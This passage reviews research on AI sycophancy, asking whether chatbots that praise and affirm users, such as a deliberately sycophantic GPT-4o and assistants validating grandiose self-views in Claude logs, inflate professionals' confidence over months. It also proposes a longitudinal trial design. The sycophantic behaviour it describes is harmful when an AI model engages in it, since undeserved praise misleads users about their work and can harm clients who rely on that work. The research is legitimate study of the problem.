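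Most professionals also have more critics nearby than a chief executive does. A junior lawyer's supervisors correct her drafts, and some of her mistakes are easy to identify. But a company's results depend on the economy and many other people, so an executive can blame poor results on something else. AI flattery should therefore affect junior professionals less, as long as they still ask colleagues for feedback. If they ask the assistant instead, they get praise and miss their colleagues' criticism, much as the executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price missed their peers' caution.

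Colleagues flatter people who have power, whereas an AI assistant praises almost anyone. That includes junior staff, who may rarely have been flattered before and cannot dismiss the praise as a response to their status. Some of this praise may help those who underrate themselves to judge their ability more accurately. But AI assistants also praise the supervisors who would normally correct junior staff. A supervising partner whose assistant praises her editing may become too sure that the drafts she approves are good. If everyone in a firm grows more confident together, they will not discover their overconfidence by comparing themselves with colleagues.

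## Studies that follow AI users over days, weeks and months

Park and colleagues tracked the companies and careers of flattered executives for about six years. Studies of AI users have been much shorter, mostly between an hour and six months. Few have kept measuring people after they stopped using the AI, which is the only way to see whether an effect persists.

### Within one session

Most people can add 27 and 56 faster than they can ask a chatbot to do it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people know this, using three experiments with 2,691 American adults. All the tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist or summarising a paragraph, took less than five minutes.

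In the second experiment, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take them with and without a chatbot, and 1,001 people did the tasks one way or the other:

| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Yu and colleagues call this overestimate of the time saved a "speedup illusion". Nearly all of it came from people underestimating how long they would take with the chatbot. Their predictions of their unaided time were only about five seconds off on average. The developers in METR's first trial may have made the same mistake.

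People predicted fairly accurately how much effort a task would take with the chatbot, but overestimated how much it would take alone (2.66 predicted versus 2.36 actual, on a seven-point scale). This error is small, but it could make people slightly too pessimistic about working unaided.

The third experiment, with 592 people, tested whether using AI corrects such beliefs. Some people had to do two tasks with a chatbot, some did two alone, and some only filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with the chatbot available. People who had just used the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. Those who had worked alone used it about as often as the questionnaire group, so the difference probably arose because using AI led people to use it more, not because working alone put them off.

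People who had started with the chatbot were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, although those who chose the chatbot took about seven seconds longer than those who did not. Both groups still generally agreed that working alone was faster, so AI use only weakened a correct belief. It had no detectable effect on people's beliefs about effort.

Yu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people use AI, overestimate the time it saves and therefore use it more. The experiment supports only parts of this loop. People answered the question about speed after choosing whether to use the chatbot, so some may have been justifying their choice. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that people may simply have kept using the tool they had been using. A stronger test would be to change people's beliefs, for example by showing them their own times, and check whether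 their choices change too.

The loop also concerns use of AI, not affirmation, but more use could bring more affirmation. If a lawyer consults her assistant twice as often, she hears twice as much praise even if the assistant's manner never changes. In the learning rule, this reduces w, the share of her feedback that comes from real outcomes. Suppose she gets ten AI replies for every ten real outcomes, so that w is 0.5. Her overestimation then settles at 6.7 points (with b = 10 and k = 0.5). If she doubles her use of AI, w falls to 1/3 and her overestimation settles at 10 points.

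Everyone assigned to the chatbot used it for the same number of tasks before the choice, and the experiment took place in a single session, so it cannot show whether the effect grows with further use or lasts until the next day.

### Five days

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One had a memory of the person's earlier conversations, one had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand, and one had no information about the person.

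In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and more useful, with each rating rising by a little over half a point between the first session and the last. People also became more willing to take its advice. These are signs that effects build up over time, but they concern people's opinions of the AI rather than of themselves.

Akbulut and colleagues measured participants' general self-efficacy, their belief in their ability to cope with problems of all kinds, at the first and last sessions. After adjustment for the first rating, the group whose chatbot had a memory ended 0.09 standard deviations below the group with the ordinary chatbot, and the questionnaire group ended level with the ordinary chatbot group. Both estimates are uncertain by about 0.15 standard deviations either way, so personalisation did not have a large effect but could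 have had a small one.

This comparison would miss any change that all three groups shared, such as greater confidence after five days of friendly advice. The experiment also varied personalisation rather than affirmation. The personalised chatbots may have been somewhat more agreeable, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests with user profiles. But Akbulut and colleagues told all their chatbots to avoid escalating the emotional content of conversations, which may have limited that effect.

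General self-efficacy is also a broad measure of how professionals judge their own ability and work. A lawyer could come to greatly overrate her briefs without feeling any better able to cope with life in general.

After the five days, people using the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. In the questionnaire group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. If professionals likewise became reluctant to consult colleagues, they would hear less criticism. But everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so the decline might have happened without one, for example because people had spent a week thinking about difficult relationships.

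### Three weeks of affirmation

The fourth study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is more relevant because it varied affirmation directly and lasted three weeks. The researchers recruited 1,400 American adults, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and included 1,364 of them in the study. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot.

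People with a chatbot were meant to have 12 conversations, four a week, each 7 to 20 turns long. They chose among 16 topics, all about a user who was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so undeserved approval could do some harm. About 84% completed all 12, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The researchers removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies in a second step, so this chatbot was probably less affirming than the assistants most people use, and therefore a better baseline.

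| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot | Change over the three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | Higher | Rose with both, and faster with the sycophantic one |
| Certainty about one's own perspective | No significant difference | Flat or slightly down |
| Rating oneself above the average person | d = 0.06, p = 0.263 | Measured only before and after |
| Rating oneself above specific people one knows | d = 0.11, p = 0.080 | Measured only before and after |
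| Intellectual humility | d = 0.01, p = 0.861 | Measured only before and after |

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Of the ratings taken after each conversation, only feeling understood grew over the three weeks. Certainty did not grow, although people using the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than those using the challenging one. As in the single-session experiments, whether affirmation seems to raise confidence depends partly on what it is compared with.

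Two of the results concern overplacement, and neither reached statistical significance. But a non-significant result is not the same as no effect. A p-value of 0.263 means that the estimate is about 1.12 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.06 / 1.12, or about 0.054. The 95% interval is then:

0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.054 = −0.05 to 0.17

At the top of this range, a typical person in the sycophantic group would rate herself higher than about 57% of the neutral group. The same calculation for ratings against specific people gives a range of −0.01 to 0.23. Given these results, a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible, particularly when people compare themselves with those they know. That comparison may matter more at work, where a lawyer is more likely to compare herself with a colleague than with the average person.

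Rathje and colleagues did find that people gave themselves higher "better than average" ratings after a single chat. Both results could be right if the single-session effect was a good mood that faded, or if it came mainly from defending an opinion. People in the three-week trial instead discussed their own questionable decisions, which may be less likely to make them feel superior.

The interval also limits how fast the effect could have been growing. If self-ratings against the average person rose by the same amount after each of the 12 conversations, the rise was probably no more than 0.17 / 12, or about 0.014 standard deviations, per conversation. At one conversation per working day, that rate would add up to about 3.5 standard deviations after a year. Growth would surely slow long before then, but even a tenth of that amount, 0.35 standard deviations, would matter, and the trial was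 too short to rule it out.

The share of an eventual effect that would appear within three weeks depends on what counts as a piece of feedback. In the learning rule without self-reinforcement, a person who moves 1% of the remaining distance towards her feedback each time has covered 1 − 0.99ⁿ of the original distance after n pieces. If every reply counts, people received between 84 and 240 pieces and would have covered 57% to 91% of the distance. The weak result would then be fairly good evidence that affirmation of this kind has little effect on overplacement. If each conversation counts only once, they would have covered 11%, and we could infer little from the result about a year of use.

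The trial was also poorly suited to finding self-reinforcement, because the chatbots kept no memory between conversations. A person who grew more confident could still seek approval within a conversation, but the chatbot could not use her reaction to supply more approval in the next one. Many commercial assistants do have memory, so self-reinforcement may be stronger outside the experiment.

In a separate experiment, the same researchers let 500 people briefly try all three chatbots, without labels, and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to. People therefore prefer an affirming chatbot to one with the affirmation removed. This fits the earlier evidence that people don't prefer extra flattery to an ordinary assistant, since the ordinary assistant already affirms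 them. The experiment doesn't show whether the preference grows with exposure, which the researchers could have tested by offering the same choice before and after the three weeks.

Affirmation did make people less satisfied with their real social interactions. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, although they spent no less time with other people. They were also more inclined to seek advice from their chatbot relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This shift appeared early and stayed about the same while the conversations continued. Nobody checked whether it lasted after the conversations ended.

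For professionals, the main limitation is that the chatbots affirmed people's personal decisions and reasoning, not their work. People rated themselves in comparison with others, and the researchers had no objective measure of anyone's ability.

### Three months of patent drafting

Professionals appear more often in the longer studies, but those studies measure what people can do and don't examine affirmation. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Two-thirds received an AI drafting assistant made by Google, and the rest had to wait until the trial ended. Google paid the direct costs and employed six of the seven authors, according to *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

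After 10 days and after 90, the lawyers drafted patents from fictional inventor notes. Attorneys at an independent firm graded the drafts for qualities such as accuracy and enforceability, without knowing who had used AI. In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that access to the assistant raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations at 10 days and 0.38 at 90 days. Most of the benefit had appeared by day 10. A lawyer judging herself by her drafts would have seen a quick improvement and then little further change.

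At the end of the trial, the lawyers also reviewed and corrected a patent application without AI. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that senior lawyers who had used the assistant for 90 days showed better judgment than those who had not, while junior lawyers showed no average gain. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the trial, puts the senior lawyers' advantage at 0.45 standard deviations and adds that the assistant had improved juniors' drafts more than seniors'.

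These results distinguish how well professionals work with AI from how well they work without it. After three months of better drafts, a senior lawyer who concluded that she had become a better lawyer would, on average, have been right, but a junior who concluded the same might have been wrong, even though the juniors' drafts had improved more. David Autor, the economist who led the work, told Fortune that young professionals should beware of an "illusion of competence". His warning is sensible, but the graders' scores don't measure whether the juniors overestimated their own ability.

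The finding about juniors is also much less certain than it sounds. Only 24 of them did the unaided task, according to the Korean summary, and 7 of those were in the group without AI. If juniors' scores varied by one standard deviation, the standard error of the difference between groups of 17 and 7 would be:

√(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations

The 95% interval would then extend about 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained without the trial detecting it. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the protocol, which adds uncertainty if those who left were doing unusually well or badly.

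Juniors with AI also had more strong scores and more weak ones on the unaided task. This may be chance, since there were so few people. If the difference is real, some juniors learned from the assistant while others fell behind, and they could not have told from their polished drafts which group they were in.

The trial could have tested self-assessment directly. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), its public registration, describes plans to ask lawyers how much they thought AI had changed the quality and speed of their work, and to survey them repeatedly during the three months about how they rated their own skill. Comparing those ratings with the blind grades would show whether juniors mistook better drafts for better judgment. The comparison would not isolate the effect of affirmation, because every lawyer with AI had the same assistant and the trial did not vary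 how much it praised them.

### When ability changes and confidence does not

People can come to overestimate themselves more even if their confidence never changes, because their ability may decline. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known example, an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the large bowel. The doctors began to use an AI system that highlights possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared how often the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies done without AI before and after they started using the system.

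The share of unaided colonoscopies in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (of 795) before AI was in routine use to 22.4% (of 648) afterwards. If each procedure is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the fall is about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the patients may have differed between the two periods, and the colonoscopies still done without AI once it was in routine use may have been unusual in some way. The doctors may also have kept their skill but become less attentive when the system was off.

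Suppose a doctor correctly believed that she found adenomas in 28% of her unaided examinations. If her rate fell to 22% and her belief stayed the same, she would be overestimating her rate by 6 percentage points, even if no one had praised her. A survey that tracked only her confidence would show no change. Riva and colleagues list the detection rate as the study's outcome but no measure of what the doctors believed about their performance, so we can't tell whether the doctors noticed any decline.

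This study is relevant because affirmation could hide a decline in skill, although the AI it examined was not a chatbot and did not compliment anyone. A lawyer whose unaided drafting slowly gets worse might normally find out from a critical colleague or a difficult week. If an AI tells her every day that her drafts are excellent, she has less reason to suspect a decline.

Using AI does not always weaken skills, however. Riva and colleagues also describe *Generative AI at work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and kept part of this improvement when the assistant was temporarily out of service, so some increase in confidence in their unaided ability would have been accurate. Studies therefore can't treat rising confidence among AI users as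 a sign of bias without also measuring their unaided ability, which could be rising or falling.

### Six months at one institute

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both confidence and accuracy repeatedly over months. The researchers surveyed students and academic staff at a German technical institute three times over about six months. The surveys included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. People who used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought the answer was correct and whether they could prove it, and the researchers checked the answers.

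The design is promising, but the samples were tiny: 21 people in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. Some people left between waves and others joined, so each wave's average covers a different set of people. Students made up 43% of the first wave and 61% of the third. Hümmer and colleagues presented the work as a pilot, with no comparison group or statistical tests.

Over the six months, daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people to 22 of 23. People remained confident that their answers were right, but became less confident that they could prove it on the harder problems. The drop in confidence might be healthy doubt about work they could not check, or it might have occurred because less experienced students joined.

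The main calibration result concerns the hardest problem, where the share of people who believed their answer was right exceeded the share who were right by 34.6 percentage points. This gap seems to compare the confidence of 17 ChatGPT users with the accuracy of all 23 people in the third wave, because only people who had used ChatGPT rated their answers. The reported accuracy of 47.8% matches 11 correct answers out of 23, while the implied 82.4% who believed they were right matches 14 out of 17.

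If so, the users' true overconfidence could be very different. If all 11 correct answers came from ChatGPT users, 65% of the users were right and the gap shrinks to about 18 points. If all 6 non-users were right, only 5 of the 17 users were, and the gap grows to about 53 points. The users were overconfident as a group in either case, but the figures would be too uncertain to show a trend over six months even if the same people had answered each time.

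### A trend in 1.5 million conversations

Company records can cover far more people than any trial. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, for instance by validating their grandiose ideas about themselves. Conversations with these signs became more common over time.

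However, this trend is measured across all conversations, and it can occur without any individual user changing. Suppose strong validation appears in 1% of conversations about work and 10% of those about personal problems. If personal conversations grow from 10% of the total to 30%, the overall rate rises from 1.9% to 3.7%, even if each user's rate for each kind of conversation stays the same. New versions of the model could also raise the overall rate without any change in the users.

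Researchers looking for accumulation or self-reinforcement in conversation logs would have to link each person's conversations over months and check whether, for example, a lawyer asking for feedback on similar drafts sought and received more praise over time. They would also have to ask her to rate her own ability and test her without the assistant, because the logs contain neither her self-estimate nor a measure of her unaided ability.

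None of the studies below combines professionals, varied affirmation, repeated self-assessment and an objective measure of performance:

| Study | Duration | Professionals | Affirmation varied | Self-assessment repeated | Objective performance measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One session | No | No | No | Yes, time taken |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | No | No, only personalisation | Yes, general self-efficacy | No |
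| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Three weeks | No | Yes | Yes, before and after | No |
| Autor and colleagues | Three months | Yes, patent lawyers | No | Planned | Yes, with and without AI |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before and after AI became routine | Yes, doctors | No | None listed | Yes, without AI |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Months | Yes, customer-support agents | No | None listed | Yes, including during outages |
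| Hümmer and colleagues | About six months | Students and academic staff | No | Yes, but in changing samples | Yes, four mathematical problems |
| Analysis of Claude conversations | Trend in traffic, no individuals followed | Mixed users | No | No | No |

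## The missing longitudinal study and how it could be run

No study found so far has varied AI affirmation among professionals for months while repeatedly comparing their self-assessments with objective scores, both with and without AI. Research on computer assistance often neglects the effects of repeated use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people change as they keep using an algorithm.

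A project at MIT comes fairly close to the missing study. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that the researchers vary both how far an assistant bends its factual answers towards the user's beliefs and how much it flatters and reassures. They also ask people about their starting confidence. But the project is about how well people use advice, and LaMontagne describes no follow-up over months.

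### Why such a study is hard to run

Many professionals no longer want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give this as the main reason for redesigning METR's trials. Their second experiment asked developers to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and more developers declined to take part than before. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours alone. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also reduced participation.

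Refusals could bias a study of self-assessment even more directly. Lawyers who doubt they can still write a brief alone may be the most likely to skip the unaided test, which would leave the more confident ones in the sample.

Participants who drop out cause a similar problem. Suppose 100 lawyers with a critical assistant overestimate their scores by an average of 5 points. If 20 who underestimate theirs by 5 points get discouraged and quit, the average overestimate among the remaining 80 is 7.5 points, although nobody's self-assessment has changed. About 16% of people with a chatbot did not finish the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, and more would probably drop out over a year of tests. Equal dropout rates don't solve the problem if different kinds of people leave each group.

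The assistant may also change during the study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of AI assistance, and list mid-study updates among the main threats to validity. If an update in June makes an affirming assistant more effusive, a rise in overconfidence in July could be mistaken for the cumulative effect of months of affirmation. The three-week trial used one fixed version of GPT-4o throughout, but few professionals would accept an ageing model for a year.

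Comparing users of different assistants would avoid some of these problems, but people who are already confident may choose affirming assistants, and their confidence would then look like a result of the affirmation.

### A trial in which everyone keeps AI

METR has already tried a design in which nobody gives up AI. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and the researchers randomised only which AI model each person used. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because the task was fixed, participants could not hold back tasks they disliked.

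A trial of affirmation could give everyone the same assistant and randomise only its style of feedback: affirming, neutral or critical. People would keep their assigned style for nine months, then all use the neutral version for three. Researchers should not switch a person's style from task to task, because praise on one task may still affect how they judge their work on the next. Wang and Baiocchi show that trials which randomise each decision separately give biased results when earlier exposure affects later decisions.

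All three versions of the assistant should point out the same errors and differ only in praise and tone. Otherwise the critical group would also get better information, as the students with the correcting chatbot did in Bo and colleagues' experiment. However, the trial would then miss any harm from an assistant that doesn't point out mistakes.

Researchers could handle updates by producing each reply in two steps. The latest model writes the reply, and a second model, which stays the same all year, adds or removes praise. The three-week trial made its neutral replies in a similar way. Researchers could then update the first model for everyone on the same day and check that the three styles still differ as much as before. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that an update need not create a wholly new intervention if researchers record the versions and the features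 that stayed the same.

Each month, participants would do two paid tasks of about an hour, one with the assistant and one without. Lawyers might draft short motions from invented facts. The two tasks need to be alike. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), 181 students scored higher on assignments with AI than on exams without it, but the exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap revealed little about AI. Randomising which task each lawyer does without the assistant would remove this problem.

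Participants should accept an hour without AI much more readily than months without it. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers that figure weak evidence, but it suggests that a long ban would be expensive.

After each task, the lawyer would predict her score and her rank among the participants, and give a range she is 90% sure contains her score. Graders would score the work without knowing who wrote it or whether AI helped. Comparing the predictions with the results would measure overestimation, overplacement and overprecision, separately for assisted and unaided work. Participants should not see their results until the year ends, because seeing scores regularly might correct the errors the trial is meant to detect.

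Researchers would also need to log the praise each person receives. Fan distinguishes the kind of help an experiment assigns from how people use it, and the two could easily diverge here. A lawyer assigned the neutral assistant may paste her drafts into another chatbot at home, so researchers should also ask participants about other tools they use. The main analysis should still compare people by the style they were assigned, since those who seek praise elsewhere may differ from those who don't.

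### Keeping a year of ratings comparable

A self-rating of 7 out of 10 may mean something different in December than it did in January, because a lawyer who has spent months reading polished AI text may expect more of a good brief. To detect this, researchers could ask her to rate the same anonymous brief both times. If she gives her own work a 7 both times but lowers the anonymous brief from 6 to 5, her self-rating hasn't changed, but she now rates her work two points above that brief instead of one.

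Predicted scores are less vulnerable to drift in participants' own standards because they refer to the graders' scale. Graders' standards can drift too, so graders should mark work from all months in random order at the end of the trial.

Asking people to predict their scores every month may also make their predictions more accurate, since the question prompts them to look for faults. Half of each group could make predictions monthly, and the other half only at the start, at month nine and at the end. If the monthly half is more accurate at month nine, the extra predictions probably helped, and the other half's results better reflect ordinary work.

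### Telling persistence, accumulation and self-reinforcement apart

Wang and Baiocchi propose that people start and stop using an algorithm at different, randomly chosen times. They designed this to study the quality of decisions, but it would also work for self-assessment. These invented figures show how much four groups of lawyers might overestimate their unaided scores in month six:

| Feedback so far | Overestimation in month six |
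|---|---|
| Neutral throughout | 5 points |
| Affirming for the first time this month | 8 points |
| Affirming since month one | 14 points |
| Affirming for five months, neutral this month | 11 points |

The immediate effect of affirmation is 3 points (8 − 5). Accumulation adds 6 (14 − 8), for a total of 9. Persistence is also 6 points (11 − 5), which is how much more the last group still overestimates itself than people who never had the affirming assistant.

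The newcomers in the second row matter because an update may have made the assistant more effusive since month one, and that alone could raise the total effect from 3 points to 9. Newcomers use the updated version too, so comparing them with long-term users in the same month shows the effect of longer exposure. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed, but even if an update changes it, the comparison would still be between randomly assigned people using the same version.

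Staggering every start and stop would leave few people in each group. The three neutral months at the end already test whether effects persist, so the most useful addition would be one group that switches from neutral to affirming feedback halfway through the nine months.

Researchers can also use those final months, when everyone has the same assistant, to test whether affirmation reinforces itself. They can count the praise in the first model's replies before the second model removes it. If lawyers from the affirming group draw more praise than lawyers from the neutral group for equally good drafts, earlier affirmation has changed how they ask. For instance, they may have got used to telling the assistant how pleased they are with their drafts, which could invite warmer replies, or they may ask for feedback more often.

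This result would show that affirmation leads to more affirmation, but not that confidence is the reason, since people may have picked up a habit. Confidence would be a more convincing explanation if the lawyers whose self-estimates had risen most also drew the most extra praise.

### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

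n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If a measure taken before the trial has a correlation r with the final one, adjusting for it multiplies n by 1 − r². The second column below assumes that overestimation has a standard deviation of 15 points:

| d | Difference in points | People per group | With a baseline correlation of 0.7 |
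|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 390 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.06 | 0.9 | 4,360 | 2,220 |

The last row matches the three-week trial's estimate for "better than average" ratings. For studies of AI and learning, Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2, which would require thousands of participants. To have 800 people left in each of three groups after a fifth drop out, the trial would have to recruit 3,000.

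A correlation of 0.7 is optimistic if researchers give only one baseline task, because a single prediction is noisy. If overestimation on one task correlates at only 0.3 with overestimation on another, adjusting for the baseline reduces the required sample from 1,570 to about 1,430. Averages of six tasks would correlate at about 0.72, so a few extra hours of testing at the start could nearly halve the sample.

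Testing whether the effect accumulates requires a separate sample size calculation. To detect a gap between two groups that grows by 0.1 standard deviations from the first month to the ninth, the trial needs about 940 people per group if scores in the two months correlate at 0.7. It needs more if participants also use other chatbots. If 30% of everyone's feedback comes from the same outside tools, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations might shrink to 0.14, which takes about twice as many people to detect.

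These samples would be unusually large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. But *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students, so samples this large are possible, at least in education.

That trial randomised whole courses for ethical and teaching reasons. With 50 lawyers per firm, randomising whole law firms would take about twice as many people as randomising individual lawyers, even if differences between firms explained only 2% of the variation in overestimation. But if individual lawyers are randomised, colleagues in different groups may influence each other. A partner using the critical assistant might become harsher about the drafts of an associate using the affirming one, which would make the groups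 more alike.

### The ethics of assigning flattery

Naveed and Fain had approval from an ethics board and limited their sycophantic chatbots to a few harmless topics. A trial at work can't be limited to harmless topics. For example, if a lawyer files a weak brief because her AI assistant praised it, her client may lose the case.

The best safeguard is probably to cap the affirming version at the amount of praise ordinary assistants already give. Nobody would then receive more flattery because of the trial, and the other two groups would receive less. The trial could not show what extra flattery does, but it would test the assistants professionals use.

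Affirmation may also help some people. The MIT researchers LaMontagne interviewed suggest that new employees who lack confidence might benefit from more encouragement. Constant criticism could harm a lawyer who already underrates herself. An independent board could review the quality of participants' work each month and end any version that makes it worse.

Participants should know that the style of feedback varies, even if they don't learn which style they received until the trial ends. This knowledge may lead them to discount praise, so the study could underestimate the effect on ordinary users.

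Employers should not see anyone's scores. Fan proposes a similar rule for students, in which researchers, rather than the instructors who give grades, control the data. The rule would also improve the data, because a lawyer who thinks the firm's partners will read her prediction may write down what she wants them to believe.

### Cheaper alternatives

A company that plans to make its assistant less flattering could switch its offices to the new version one at a time, a month apart and in random order, and test staff throughout. The customer-support study that Riva and colleagues describe used a staggered rollout, but that company was introducing the assistant for the first time. To isolate the effect of affirmation, the offices would need to have the assistant already and change only its tone.

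Developers sometimes change a model's tone for everyone, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Such changes require nothing from researchers, but they leave no comparison group, and the publicity may make users more sceptical of praise at the same time. A developer could instead give the new tone to a random half of its users first. It could see in its logs how people's requests changed, but would still have to invite some users to take tests.

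The cheapest option is to ask participants to predict their scores in trials that already grade professionals' work over several months. Each prediction takes about a minute. Comparing predictions with actual scores would show whether overestimation grows as people use AI, and researchers could check whether it grows faster among those whose assistants praise them more. Without randomly assigning praise, though, researchers could not tell whether praise had made people overconfident or whether overconfident people had drawn more praise.
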